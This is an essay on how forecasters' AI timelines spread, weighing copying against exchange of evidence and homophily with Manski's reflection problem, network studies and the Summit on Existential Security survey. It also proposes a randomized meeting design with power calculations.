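Two surveys have come close to a natural experiment, though they tested the effect of news rather than of a published forecast. One of them, the online survey for 2025, was open when OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* compares answers from before and after the announcement. o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath, which made the earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025 out of date by the end of 2024. Later respondents gave much higher figures. So one announcement can shift a whole group's forecasts within weeks without any copying, although the later respondents may also have differed from the earlier ones in other ways.

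LEAP's spring 2026 survey ran from 20 April to 11 May. On 8 May, METR reported that a new model could complete software tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% success, about double the previous best. The panel's median forecasts for the end of the year were between 3 and 3.5 hours. Comparing the answers given before and after METR's report would show how much it changed these forecasts and whether panellists' AGI dates also changed.

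The months after *AI 2027* came out may offer a better test of copying than its publication. Kokotajlo moved his median later in those months, while AI companies kept releasing stronger models. People who had copied his date should have moved later too, while those reacting mainly to new releases had less reason to, unless they had also noticed how slowly SWE-bench scores were rising that year.

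## What attendance and communication records show

Guest lists, office directories and message logs show who had been talking to whom, which published dates don't. Combining these records with published dates could show whether people who meet end up with the same AI timeline, but little of this data exists for AI forecasters. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's meetup figures couldn't show whether meetups had changed anyone's mind, and more detailed attendance records would have the same weakness.

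### Why friends think alike

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, start with a question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? They give six reasons why a boy called Ian might say yes about his friend Joey. Joey's example might inspire him, or Joey might have infected him with a parasite that suppresses the fear of falling. The two might be friends because they both like jumping off bridges. They might instead have become friends because they met in a thrill-seekers' club, or because they both love roller coasters, and the same appetite for thrills makes them jump. Or they might both be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it was collapsing and jumping was safer than staying.

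Suppose Ines has lunch every week with a colleague, Tomas, and both forecast AGI in 2033. Tomas may have persuaded her. They may have met at a reading group for people who expect AGI soon. They may both tend to trust that trends will continue, which would explain why they enjoy each other's company and why they both expect AGI early. Or they may have seen the same model release. Giving Tomas a good reason to change his mind should eventually change hers too, but only if he persuaded her.

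The reading group and the shared trust in trends are examples of homophily, since Ines and Tomas became friends because they were already alike. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because each has recently had an injury. The injuries also change their weight, so one friend's weight seems to have affected the other's. A researcher who had asked about injuries could allow for this, but nobody can list every trait that makes people become friends, and recording even the obvious ones is very expensive.

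### The reflection problem

Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, describes a further difficulty, which he calls the reflection problem. It arises when a researcher tries to tell from the behaviour of a group's members whether the group's average behaviour influences them. The average consists of the members' own behaviour, so the two will match whether or not there is any influence.

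Here is an example with dates. Two offices have been shown private demonstrations of unreleased AI systems. Everyone in the first office has seen one, and everyone in the second has seen four. Someone who had seen none would say 2045. Let *y* be the number of years by which a person's date is earlier than that, *ȳ* the average of *y* in the person's office, and *k* the number of demonstrations seen. Suppose that

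*y* = *βȳ* + *γk*,

where *β* is the pull of colleagues' dates and *γ* is the direct effect of one demonstration, in years. Since everyone in an office has seen the same demonstrations, they all end up at the same date, and

*ȳ* = *γk* / (1 − *β*).

The first office says 2042 and the second says 2033. Each of these explanations fits perfectly:

| Explanation | *β* | *γ* | Office with one demonstration | Office with four |
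|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody copies | 0 | 3 | 2042 | 2033 |
| People copy a fair amount | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2042 | 2033 |
| People copy a lot | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2042 | 2033 |

More offices would help only if people within an office had seen different numbers of demonstrations. Suppose a person who has seen one more demonstration than her colleagues forecasts a date 1.5 years earlier than theirs, but an office whose average is one demonstration higher has an average forecast 3 years earlier. The extra 1.5 years must then come from the office, and *β* is 0.5. The offices would also need different average numbers of demonstrations, because otherwise their average dates would all be the same and there would be nothing to compare. In the working-paper version, Manski (1991) writes that the effect can be measured only if group membership and the things that affect people directly are "moderately" related.

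Even this calculation assumes that colleagues can influence Ines only through their dates. Manski distinguishes two kinds of social effect. An effect is endogenous if a person's behaviour depends on how others in the group behave, and exogenous if it depends on their other characteristics. In his example, a teenager's decision whether to leave school may depend on how many classmates leave (endogenous) or on how well off the classmates' families are (exogenous).

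Among forecasters, copying dates is an endogenous effect. But colleagues may instead describe to Ines the demonstrations they have seen, without ever mentioning a date. Her forecast then depends on *k̄*, the office's average number of demonstrations, and the equation becomes

*y* = *βȳ* + *γk* + *δk̄*,

where *δ* measures how much her colleagues' evidence moves her. The difference between offices is now (*γ* + *δ*)/(1 − *β*) years per demonstration. With *γ* at 1.5, this comes to 3 years if *β* is 0.5 and *δ* is zero, so that people copy dates and exchange no evidence. It also comes to 3 years if *β* is zero and *δ* is 1.5, so that they exchange evidence and copy nothing. A researcher who knew everyone's date, everyone's office and exactly which demonstrations each person had attended still couldn't tell private exchange of evidence from copying.

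The researcher would also have to know whose opinions influence each person. Ines may pay little attention to her office and a lot to a chat group of eight friends at five organisations. Manski found that researchers can't tell from data on behaviour which group people follow, and that a wrong guess can produce convincing but meaningless results. Suppose a researcher assumes that people follow those in their office who have seen the same number of demonstrations. The equation gives everyone in such a group the same date, so each person seems to conform perfectly, and seeing demonstrations seems to have no effect of its own. If the researcher had instead asked only how dates vary with office and demonstrations, the same data would have fitted a theory with no social influence.

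Manski thought this helped explain why many economists dismissed social effects while sociologists considered them fundamental. Neither side had to change its view, because the question couldn't readily be settled with the available data on behaviour. Disagreement over whether AI timelines spread by copying or by argument could persist for the same reason.

### Knowing exactly who talks to whom

A complete record of friendships and messages seems much more promising than office averages. If Tomas shortened his timeline in March and Ines, who talks to him every week, shortened hers in June, the timing suggests that he influenced her.

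Shalizi and Thomas prove that this inference fails whenever people choose their friends partly on a trait that nobody has recorded. Suppose people who trust trends bring their dates forward by two years whenever a strong new model comes out, everyone else does so by six months, and friends are mostly of the same type. Tomas's move of two years in March suggests that he trusts trends. Ines is his friend, so she probably trusts them too, and will probably move two years when another strong model comes out in June. His earlier move predicts hers even though neither has influenced the other.

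To solve the problem, the researcher has to measure the hidden trait, or enough other things to capture its effect on either friendships or forecasts. Otherwise the conclusion depends on knowing from some other source that no such trait exists. Controlling for Ines's own March forecast isn't enough, because it only partly reveals her type. Following friendships as they form and end isn't enough either.

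Several well-known studies have tried to get round this. In one, discussed by Shalizi and Thomas, Aral and colleagues (2009) studied how an online service spread among users of an instant messaging network. They recorded 46 characteristics of each user, then compared similar users who did and didn't have a contact already using the service. This should remove a lot of false influence, but if two users shared an interest that none of the 46 characteristics captured, its effect would still look like influence. For AI forecasters, the hidden traits might include trust in trends, tolerance for sounding odd, and how much science fiction someone read as a teenager, none of which a message log contains.

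Another approach uses one-sided friendships. Christakis and Fowler, who studied whether obesity spreads between friends, looked at cases where only one person named the other as a friend. A new fast-food restaurant should affect both people equally, so if the person who did the naming follows the other more than the reverse, this looks like influence. Shalizi and Thomas tested this reasoning on simulated groups of 400 people who had no influence on each other. The simulated people tended to befriend others who resembled them on a hidden trait, and preferred to name friends near the middle of that trait's range. The supposed sign of influence appeared in about 77% of 5,000 runs, when it should have appeared in about half.

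This argument would not settle whether Daniel Kokotajlo influences newcomers' AI timelines. Thousands of newcomers know his date and he knows hardly any of theirs, so if their dates follow his, he may well be influencing them. But prominent forecasters probably differ from newcomers in how closely they watch AI and how quickly they revise, and this alone could make his date change before theirs.

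The same confusion can make a trait seem to affect people's choices when it doesn't. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network of two clusters in which people with the same trait mostly knew each other. Each person started with a random choice between two options. At each step, a random person copied a random neighbour's choice (or, very occasionally, did the opposite). The trait had no effect on the choices, yet after a few hundred steps it predicted them well. In one run, the relationship between trait and choice later reversed.

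A similar process could lead AI forecasters in different professions to give different dates. If superforecasters mostly talk to superforecasters, their later dates may depend much more on which dates their circle happened to hear first than on forecasting skill. The simulated people had no evidence and no reason to prefer either option, so real groups should be harder to sway. Still, a correlation between profession and AI timeline isn't good evidence that the profession's way of thinking produces the timeline.

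### A guest list with dates

In February 2026, people invited to the Summit on Existential Security answered a survey about AGI before they met. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs this small gathering for leaders working on existential risk. The published results cover 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote most of the survey report. Its human co-authors say they checked every claim by hand and found no errors.

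The survey defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. A job counted if machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people, even if nobody was using them. The median attendee gave 2033 as the year by which AGI was 50% likely. The middle half of answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. Among the 48 who also gave a year for a 25% chance, the median was 2030. Several said physical jobs had made their answers later, one of them by one to three years.

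These dates are unusually close together. One commenter, reading from a chart of AI Impacts' 2023 results, estimated that the middle half of that survey's respondents had medians from about 2045 to beyond 2120, a range of more than 75 years, compared with five at the Summit. Another commenter attributed the difference to the definition, since AI Impacts asked about *all* tasks or occupations and the Summit asked about 90% of jobs. This probably explains part of it, because people who agree about most jobs can disagree enormously about the last few, and the date for every occupation depends entirely on those last few. But the first commenter thought the main reason was that the surveys covered different people, which is also plausible.

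The Summit's guests were unlikely to be typical. titotal, the forum user whose criticism helped correct the LEAP report, pointed out that people who think AGI is very far off have less reason to work on AI safety and so rarely become leaders in it. Researchers who worry about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists, and would probably not attend a summit on existential security.

This kind of selection can produce a tight cluster by itself. Suppose there are 300 researchers in three groups of 100, with median forecasts of 2033, 2048 and 2075. If 30% of the first group, 10% of the second and 2% of the third go into AI safety, the field would have 42 people, 30 of whom say 2033. The field's median would then be 2033, compared with 2048 for all 300 researchers, even though nobody changed their forecast.

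The 59 attendees agreed much less about danger than about dates. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, but the middle half of answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%. Some of this spread arose because respondents understood "disempowerment" in different ways. People with earlier dates had a weak tendency to see more risk (the correlation was −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation). DeMarzo and colleagues' model of repeated averaging predicts that people's views on different questions will line up along one spectrum, which doesn't describe these attendees well. Belonging to the same circle evidently hadn't given them a full set of shared opinions, though the correlation would tend to be low anyway in a group whose dates hardly vary.

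### The dispute over the Summit survey

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the survey was partly an echo chamber. He said the organisers invited people partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of ideas, told them to read memos by some of the most central people in that cluster, polled them, and then reported that leaders in the field agreed. He guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

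His example was about priorities. Several widely read memos, which the organisers had put on the reading list, argued for more work on the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power. In the survey, 43 of the 59 attendees wanted more effort on this problem.

One of the organisers accepted part of this. The agenda included talks on the subject, some of the most popular memos were about it, and some people took the survey after reading them. But the organisers had soon begun ranking memos by attendees' votes, and the memos on this danger did well, while some that the organisers had picked out at the start did worse. The organiser thought many attendees had taken the survey before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, but didn't have complete data.

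Both could be right. The votes show that the memos were popular with attendees, but not whether attendees already agreed with the memos or were persuaded by them. The organiser's point about timing would be stronger with figures to support it. If people who answered before the memos went up gave the same priorities as people who answered later, Kulveit's explanation would look much weaker.

It would still leave his complaint about invitations, which others discussed. One commenter listed five schools of thought that the Summit might have missed, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The commenter also suggested checking whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the consensus from each school, a stricter test than headcounts.

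The argument applies less directly to AI timelines. Kulveit didn't claim that the memos promoted a date, and most of these people had probably been asked for their timelines many times. The guest list could still have narrowed the range of dates, because people who share a view of AI risk often roughly agree on when AGI will come.

A single survey can't show that the attendees had converged. They might always have had dates near 2033 and been invited because of it. Or they might have started with dates anywhere from 2028 to 2060 and moved to 2033 after years of talking and reading the same reports. Either history could produce the same 59 answers. The survey also can't show any effect of talking at the Summit, since people answered it beforehand. Only repeated answers from the same people would show whether their dates were converging, and no later survey appears to have been published. If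 anyone recorded dates at the earlier Summit in 2023, the answers of people who attended both would be more informative than those of the other guests.

### A hurricane and a lottery for rooms

Researchers can avoid the problem of homophily if chance decides who meets. In August 2012, as Hurricane Isaac approached New Orleans, the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting there less than 48 hours before it was due to start. The programme was already complete, so it lists thousands of people who would otherwise have met.

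De Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, used the cancellation to measure how a conference affects the papers presented there. They compared papers from the cancelled meeting with those from the previous three years, then subtracted the change over the same period at a similar conference in the Midwest. That conference took place in April, so the hurricane couldn't have affected it. Subtracting its change removes any trend shared by political science papers in general. Their data covered 29,142 papers.

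Four years later, 14.5% of the papers from the cancelled meeting had at least one citation. De Leon and McQuillin estimate that the figure would have been five to six percentage points higher, or about 20%, if the meeting had gone ahead. The association had sent all participants a printed programme after the cancellation, so people could still find out who was working on what, but they missed the chance to talk about it.

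The citations may have been lost because fewer people heard about the papers, or because authors missed comments that would have helped them improve their work. Citations from participants and from outsiders both fell by about 45%, whereas participants' citations should have fallen most if publicity was the main benefit. Citations from people in the same conference session fell by nearly 100%, but these are so rare that the estimate is uncertain. Less established authors seemed to gain mainly because the meeting helped them develop their papers, and there were signs that well-known authors gained from publicity.

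These records don't measure belief. A political scientist may cite a paper because she disagrees with it, or may be persuaded at a meeting and never cite the work. But the result is some evidence against the idea that meetings add nothing once everyone can read the same material. Forecasters who needed only published reports could stay at home, and many seem to think they learn more by attending.

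Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, used the same cancellation to study who wrote papers together afterwards. With data on 17,467 academics, they found that missing the meeting made people 16% less likely to write a paper with another participant. The whole effect came from collaborations between people at different institutions. New collaborations after the cancelled meeting were also more likely to form within existing cliques. The storm also stopped the job market that normally runs alongside the meeting, which might explain part of the effect.

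A conference of several thousand people therefore seems to connect groups that otherwise wouldn't meet. If beliefs spread the way co-authorships do, a large open conference could bring different groups of AI forecasters closer to agreement, while weekly lunches in one office would mostly increase agreement within that office. A small invited summit could do either, depending on the guest list. This is a guess, since people can write a paper together and still disagree about its subject.

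Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) ran a randomized experiment at Harvard Medical School, reported in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. The school was offering up to $800,000 in grants for new uses of medical imaging, and applicants had to attend one of three evening events. The researchers randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of roughly 30 to 40 people. For 45 minutes, half of each room stood beside posters of their ideas while the other half walked around and talked to them. The halves then swapped roles for another 45 minutes.

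Among pairs who attended on the same night, 0.28% of those in the same room later applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of those in different rooms. This 75% increase amounts to only eight more pairs, 19 instead of the 11 expected without any effect, and is significant at the 5% or 10% level depending on the method. Being in the same room helped even though everyone later received a booklet with all the participants' posters and contact details.

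People were assigned to rooms at random, but those who shared a room were not all equally likely to work together. Of the 19 pairs from the same room who applied together, 58% worked in the same clinical area, compared with 27% of the pairs from different rooms. Random meetings seem to have had the most effect on people who already had a lot in common. If that is also true of AI forecasters, seating sceptics next to people who expect AGI in 2030 may change less than an organiser hopes. The eight weeks of argument between opposed camps also suggested this.

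Like the hurricane studies, this experiment measured what people did together, not what they believed. The same design could be used to study beliefs, and if people in the same room then moved towards the same AI timeline, homophily couldn't explain it. But assigning rooms by lottery wouldn't separate *β* from *δ*. Ines might have changed her forecast because someone at a poster described a demonstration she hadn't seen, or because six people in the room told her they expected 2032.

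## How to test private exchange against copying

If researchers assign forecasters to rooms by lottery, they can show that other people influenced a forecaster, but not whether she copied their dates or learned from their evidence. To find that out, they would have to record her reasons as well as her date, and control which public forecasts she sees.

Nobody appears to have published a study like this on AI timelines. The design here is an illustration, and its example forecasts and effects are invented.

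### Predictions that differ

| Route | Who moves | When | Towards which date | Do reasons move too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private exchange of evidence | People who talk to someone with evidence they lack | After the conversation | Wherever the evidence points, which may be beyond the other person's date | Yes, and the listener can explain them |
| Copying a public forecast | People who see the forecast, whoever they talk to | After they see it | The published date, from both sides | Hardly at all |
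| Common shock | Nearly everyone who hears the news, including people who talk to nobody | After the news | No single date, but mostly in the same direction | Yes, and everyone mentions the same news |
| Selection | Nobody has to | The agreement exists before they meet | None | No |

When a forecaster moves past the other person's date, it is a useful sign of exchange rather than copying. If Ines forecasts 2040, talks to a friend who says 2033 and then changes her forecast to 2031, she can't simply have copied him. She may have combined his evidence with something she already knew. The timing of a change is much less useful, because a conversation, a new report and a model release can all happen in the same week.

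If a colleague repeats a published number to Ines, the result doesn't fit neatly into any row. She changes her forecast after a conversation, as she would if she had heard new evidence, but she moves it towards the published date and has no new reasons for the change.

### One meeting, step by step

1. Two weeks before a meeting, everyone privately gives the years by which they think AGI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely, all using the same written definition. They also list their three strongest reasons and the published forecasts they remember reading.
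2. A week later, they answer the same questions again without seeing their earlier answers.
3. On the morning of the meeting, the organisers draw half of the attendees by lottery and show them a named public forecast that uses the same definition of AGI. The forecast should be new, since people who have already read it can't serve as a comparison.
4. Another lottery decides who talks to whom. Everyone has two half-hour conversations, each with a different partner.
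5. That evening, everyone privately gives their dates and reasons again. They do this once more a month later.

The answers are private so that nobody has to protect a reputation. The last round is there because anchoring tends to wear off. Asking for a probability by 2035 as well as a year would help, since people can't answer the probability question by repeating "2032".

Two experiments on subjects other than forecasting have arranged conversations in this way. Hasan and Koning (2019), in *Conversations and Idea Generation*, used randomly chosen conversation partners at a startup boot camp. Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Engineering Serendipity*, ran a field experiment at a medical symposium with 15,817 pairs of scientists, some of whom got an extra chance to meet face to face.

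### Two gaps

The researchers can then fit this equation, separately for the people who saw the public forecast and the people who didn't:

change in date = *a* + *b* × (partners' earlier date − own earlier date) + *c* × (public date − own earlier date).

This adds a second gap to the event-study equation. As before, *a* is the shift everyone makes. People close a share *b* of the gap to their partners and a share *c* of the gap to the public forecast. Homophily can't explain *b*, because partners were assigned by lottery.

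Suppose Ines starts at 2040, her two partners average 2035 and the public forecast is 2032. If *a* is −0.5, *b* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.3, her predicted change is

−0.5 + 0.2 × (−5) + 0.3 × (−8) = −3.9 years,

which puts her at about 2036. Now suppose *c* is 0.1 among the people who didn't see the forecast. Then seeing it accounts for only 0.2 of the gap, or 1.6 of Ines's 3.9 years. The remaining 0.1 could come from partners who mentioned the forecast, from people who had read it before the meeting or from careless first answers.

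The equation alone can't show whether *b* comes from dates or from evidence. The organisers could separate the two by telling some pairs to exchange dates without reasons, and others to exchange reasons without dates or probabilities. If people in the second kind of pair still move towards their partners' forecasts, they aren't just copying a number. The test isn't conclusive, since a person who describes an alarming experiment reveals roughly what he expects.

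As another check, two readers who don't know who talked to whom can look for reasons that appear in Ines's evening list and in her partner's earlier list, but not in her own earlier ones. Some matches will be coincidences, because a few arguments are popular with everyone, so the readers should make the same comparison using the earlier list of someone she didn't meet. If 30% of people seem to pick up a reason from a partner and 12% seem to pick one up from a stranger, the conversations probably account for about 18 of those 30 percentage points.

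The public forecast needs a similar check, because readers may find its argument convincing. Some readers could be shown only the date, and others both the date and the argument. If both groups change their forecasts by the same amount, the argument probably contributed little.

### Convergence that isn't there

People don't give exactly the same date every time they're asked, even if nothing has changed their minds, so they can appear to have moved towards a public forecast they never saw.

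In the following example, nobody changes their mind. Two people believe the date is 2034 and two believe it is 2042, but each person's answer before the meeting is off by two years. To keep the arithmetic simple, their answers after the meeting match their beliefs exactly. The public date is 2032.

| Person | Real view | First answer | Second answer | After the meeting | Change from first | Change from second |
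|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2034 | 2032 | 2032 | 2034 | +2 | +2 |
| B | 2034 | 2036 | 2036 | 2034 | −2 | −2 |
| C | 2042 | 2040 | 2044 | 2042 | +2 | −2 |
| D | 2042 | 2044 | 2040 | 2042 | −2 | +2 |

Suppose the researchers ask only once before the meeting, and (leaving partners aside) compare each person's change with the gap between their first answer and 2032. The fitted value of *c* is 0.2, as if everyone had closed a fifth of the gap. The problem is that the first answer appears on both sides of the equation. Person D's first answer is two years too late, which makes her gap two years too wide and also makes her later return to 2042 look like movement towards 2032. In general, the false pull is

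variance of the errors / (variance of the errors + variance of people's real views),

which here is 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2.

Asking the experts twice beforehand solves this. The researchers measure the gap from the first answer and the change from the second, so an error in one is unrelated to an error in the other. In the example, *c* then falls to exactly zero.

If the forecast has an effect, this method slightly understates it. Suppose everyone really closes 30% of the gap between their view and 2032. Using the first answer on both sides gives a *c* of 0.44. Using both answers gives 0.24, because errors in the first answer still make the measured gap inaccurate. We can estimate the size of those errors by comparing the two early answers. For each extra year in someone's first answer, the second is only 0.8 years later on average, and dividing 0.24 by 0.8 gives the correct 0.3. Gillen, Snowberg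 and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, developed corrections for noisy answers using repeated paid surveys of Caltech students. When they repeated three classic experiments, the results changed substantially.

Comparing the viewers with people who didn't see the forecast is a second safeguard, since both groups' answers are equally noisy. In the example, *c* would be 0.44 for the viewers and 0.2 for the others, so the difference is again 0.24.

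The estimate of *b* is less vulnerable to this error. Everyone in the equation faces the same public date, so *c* depends entirely on how people's changes vary with their own earlier answers, and any false convergence is counted in *c*. The estimate of *b* depends on which partners people happened to get. Noise in the partners' answers makes it too small rather than showing a pull where none exists.

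Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, deliberately produced false convergence. Thirteen students rated the attractiveness of 280 faces from 1 to 8. After each rating, the experimenters told them that other students' average rating was on the screen but hidden from them. In fact, a computer had picked the group rating, usually above or below the student's own. Half an hour later the students rated the faces again, and seemed to have moved towards the group ratings they had never seen (a coefficient of 0.082, *p* < 0.001). The effect disappeared once Yu and Chen controlled for the first rating (0.005, *p* = 0.54).

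Some such conformity can still be real. Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, ran a similar experiment with 54 students and showed the group's ratings to only half of them. Both halves seemed to conform, but the half who saw the ratings did so more. The researchers also warn against relying only on an adjustment for first answers, since people who give extreme answers may pay more attention to what others think. Someone who says 2075 among people who say 2033 may well do that, and the adjustment could then remove some real influence, whereas using a comparison group would not.

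The organisers could easily add a placebo question as a check, such as when people will first land on Mars, and ask afterwards whether the subject came up. If it didn't, one partner's Mars forecast should have no effect on the other's. An effect as strong as the one on AGI forecasts would suggest a fault in the study. The question shouldn't be about computer chips or robots, because a conversation about AI could easily change people's minds about those too.

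### How many forecasters it would take

Suppose the researchers want to compare the average change in two equally large groups, one that saw the public forecast and one that didn't. They want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level. If changes have a standard deviation of *s* years and the true difference is *d* years, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s*/*d*)² ≈ 15.7 × (*s*/*d*)² people.

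The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, so with a standard deviation of three years, detecting a two-year effect takes about 36 people per group and detecting a one-year effect takes about 141.

The same formula gives the smallest effect that some real gatherings could have detected, if half of the people had seen a forecast and everyone had finished:

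| Gathering | People | Smallest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of argument between opposed camps | 22 | 3.6 years |
| Summit on Existential Security, public survey answers | 59 | 2.2 years |
| A Harvard talk on AI risk, matched answers | 89 | 1.8 years |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 169 | 1.3 years |
| Harvard Medical School evenings | 402 | 0.8 years |

The Harvard talk gives a rough idea of how many people drop out. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but not about timelines. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards, but only 89 answered both times. If the same share of participants answered both times, a study that needs 282 complete sets of answers to detect a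 one-year effect would have to start with about 570 people.

After an hour of talk, conversation and questions, 35 of the 89 had changed their answer, 29 to a higher risk. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their answer and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, eight kept their answer and two lowered it. Noisy answers can't easily explain a rise in the whole group's average. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure could, since the audience had just heard Soares argue that AI threatens human extinction. There was no comparison group that missed the talk. Ten experts are too few to prove much, but their answers suggest that professional forecasters will move less than a general audience. If so, a study of forecasters would need more people.

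The number of people needed also depends heavily on the choice of public forecast. The median attendee at the Summit said 2033. If such a group closed 30% of the gap to a forecast of 2032, the average would move by less than four months, and detecting that would take about 1,570 people per group. With a forecast of 2043, closing 30% of the gap would move the average by three years, and 16 people per group would be enough. But people may not take a forecast so far from their own seriously. The researchers should also look at *c*, since the average may hardly move if attendees start on both sides of the public date.

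Asking each person twice beforehand also reduces the number of people needed. If all the variation in changes comes from noisy answers, subtracting the average of the two early answers instead of a single one reduces the number needed in each group by a quarter, from 141 to about 106. Showing the forecast to whole tables instead of individuals increases the number needed. With tables of eight and a correlation of 0.1 between the changes of people at the same table, each group needs 1.7 times as many people, or about 240 instead of 141.

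### Results that would favour each route

Private exchange of evidence would be the best explanation if people moved their forecasts towards their partners' even when they exchanged no dates, could explain their partners' reasons that evening, and kept most of the change a month later. A large *b* alone wouldn't be enough to support that explanation.

Copying the public forecast would be the best explanation if *c* were clearly higher among people who saw that forecast, if those with earlier dates and those with later dates both moved towards it, and if they gained few new reasons. The case for copying would be stronger if seeing the date alone had as much effect as seeing the date with the argument.

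A common shock, such as news, should show up in *a*, but so would anything the meeting did to everyone, such as a frightening opening speech. To separate the two, the researchers would need forecasts from people who wanted to attend but didn't. If those forecasts moved by the same amount as the attendees' forecasts, the news is a better explanation than the meeting.

Selection would be the best explanation if *a*, *b* and *c* were all near zero and the attendees' forecasts had been much closer together from the start than those of people who declined or weren't invited. Random pairing removes selection from the estimate of *b*, but it doesn't make the attendees representative.

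The hardest result to interpret would be a *b* above zero only among pairs who exchanged dates, with no sign of new reasons. Ines would evidently have deferred to her partner, but the study couldn't show whether he based his date on unpublished evidence or took it from a published report that he read last year and no longer remembers.

The lottery for the public forecast helps a little here. Some people who didn't see it talked to partners who did, and others talked to partners who didn't. If only the first group moves towards the public date, their partners must have passed it on. This effect is likely to be small. Suppose the public date is ten years from everyone's view, people who see it close 30% of the gap, and their partners then close 20% of the resulting three-year difference. The partners move by 0.6 years. Detecting that shift takes about 390 people in each group. Each group is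 about a quarter of the attendees if everyone has one partner, so the meeting would need nearly 1,600 people. The effect could be larger if partners quoted the public forecast directly, but a record of what they said would be a more practical way to find out whether they did.

### What messages can add

Private messages show what forecasters told each other and when. Researchers could sort each message about timelines into one of four kinds: a date alone, a date with a named source, an argument, or a piece of new evidence. The people sorting them shouldn't know whose forecasts changed. If the forecasters also gave a private forecast every week, researchers could compare how forecasts changed in weeks when someone received only a date with how they changed in weeks when someone received an argument.

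Suppose Tomas posts a link to a new report on Monday with the words "2032 now", and Ines moves her forecast to 2032 on Tuesday. On Thursday, he explains which part of the report convinced him. His explanation can't have caused her move, because she moved first. If she had instead moved on Friday and repeated his explanation in her reasons, that would look much more like learning from an argument, though she could still have been deferring to him.

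The record can also show who first mentioned a date. If a group had settled on 2032 a month before the report came out, its members didn't get the date from the published version. They may have seen a draft, though, because forecasters often ask friends for comments before publishing.

Unrecorded conversations can make the source of an argument look like the person who copied it. If Ines gives Tomas an argument at lunch and he posts it that afternoon before she does, the log will make her seem to be following him. Lane and colleagues used electronic badges to record which scientists interacted at their symposium. Similar badges would show that Ines and Tomas met, but not who made the argument. A two-minute diary each evening might show that, if people remembered to fill it in.

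Even a complete record of messages can't rule out homophily, so messages are most useful alongside random pairing and are a poor substitute for it.

### Using friends of friends

When random assignment isn't possible, economists sometimes use missing links in a network. *Identification of peer effects through social networks* (Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin, 2009) shows how these can solve the reflection problem. Suppose Ines listens to Tomas and Tomas listens to Ruth, but Ines never hears from Ruth. Anything about Ruth that affects Ines must then pass through Tomas.

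Say Ruth sees one extra demonstration and moves two years earlier. Tomas copies half of any change in her date, and the demonstration she describes to him moves him one more year, so he also moves two years. Ines copies half of any change in Tomas's date and moves one year. A researcher who sees only these changes can work backwards:

- Ines moved half as far as Tomas, so the pull of dates is 1/2.
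- Half of Ruth's two-year change explains one year of Tomas's, so the other year came from the evidence she gave him.

This separates copying from exchanging evidence, which records of offices and their members couldn't do. But it works only if Tomas doesn't pass Ruth's evidence on to Ines. If he does, the method can fail completely. Suppose nobody copies dates, Ruth's description moves Tomas by two years, and his less vivid version moves Ines by one. The changes are the same as before, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that people copy. This is a risk with forecasters because they can easily pass on an argument. Bramoullé and colleagues applied their method to teenagers' participation in clubs and sports, using characteristics such as parents' work, which one teenager can't pass on to another.

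The method also can't work if people interact only within separate groups of equal size, because the network then lacks the gaps the method relies on. Bramoullé and colleagues expect weak results when nearly everyone talks to everyone, and they warn that the method doesn't remove the problem of homophily based on unrecorded traits.

In *Empirical Challenges with Peers-of-Peers Instruments in the Linear-In-Means Model*, Canen and Chadha (2026) find that the method also works poorly in very sparse networks, and works best when people have a moderate number of contacts. In a network linking US legislators who had attended the same schools, the most common number of contacts was zero, as was the most common number of contacts' contacts. When they reanalysed a study of alliances in the Second Congo War with a test that allows for weak information, the range of plausible effects became much wider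 and included zero. A single AI safety office may be too dense for the method, and a list of published forecasters with few recorded contacts may be too sparse.

Meeting organisers could create suitable gaps by arranging conversations in chains, with each person talking to two people who don't talk to each other. They could then show a public forecast to one person in each chain and see how far it spread. Even a strong result might not explain why people changed their forecasts. In their later survey, *Peer Effects in Networks*, Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin conclude that network data generally can't identify the motives behind peer effects.

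### Getting forecasters to take part

Employees of AI companies may know about unreleased systems and have signed agreements not to discuss them. If researchers record their conversations, they will probably keep quiet about the evidence the researchers are looking for. The researchers could instead ask them afterwards to tick a box saying whether they shared or heard anything unpublished, without describing it. This would make the reasons harder to check, but more people might answer honestly.

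Removing names isn't enough to protect people in such a small field, because a forecast of 2029, a job title and a city could identify someone. Message logs also include messages from people who never volunteered. The researchers would have to get permission from everyone in a chat group or delete the non-volunteers' messages, which could remove the message a forecaster got a date from.

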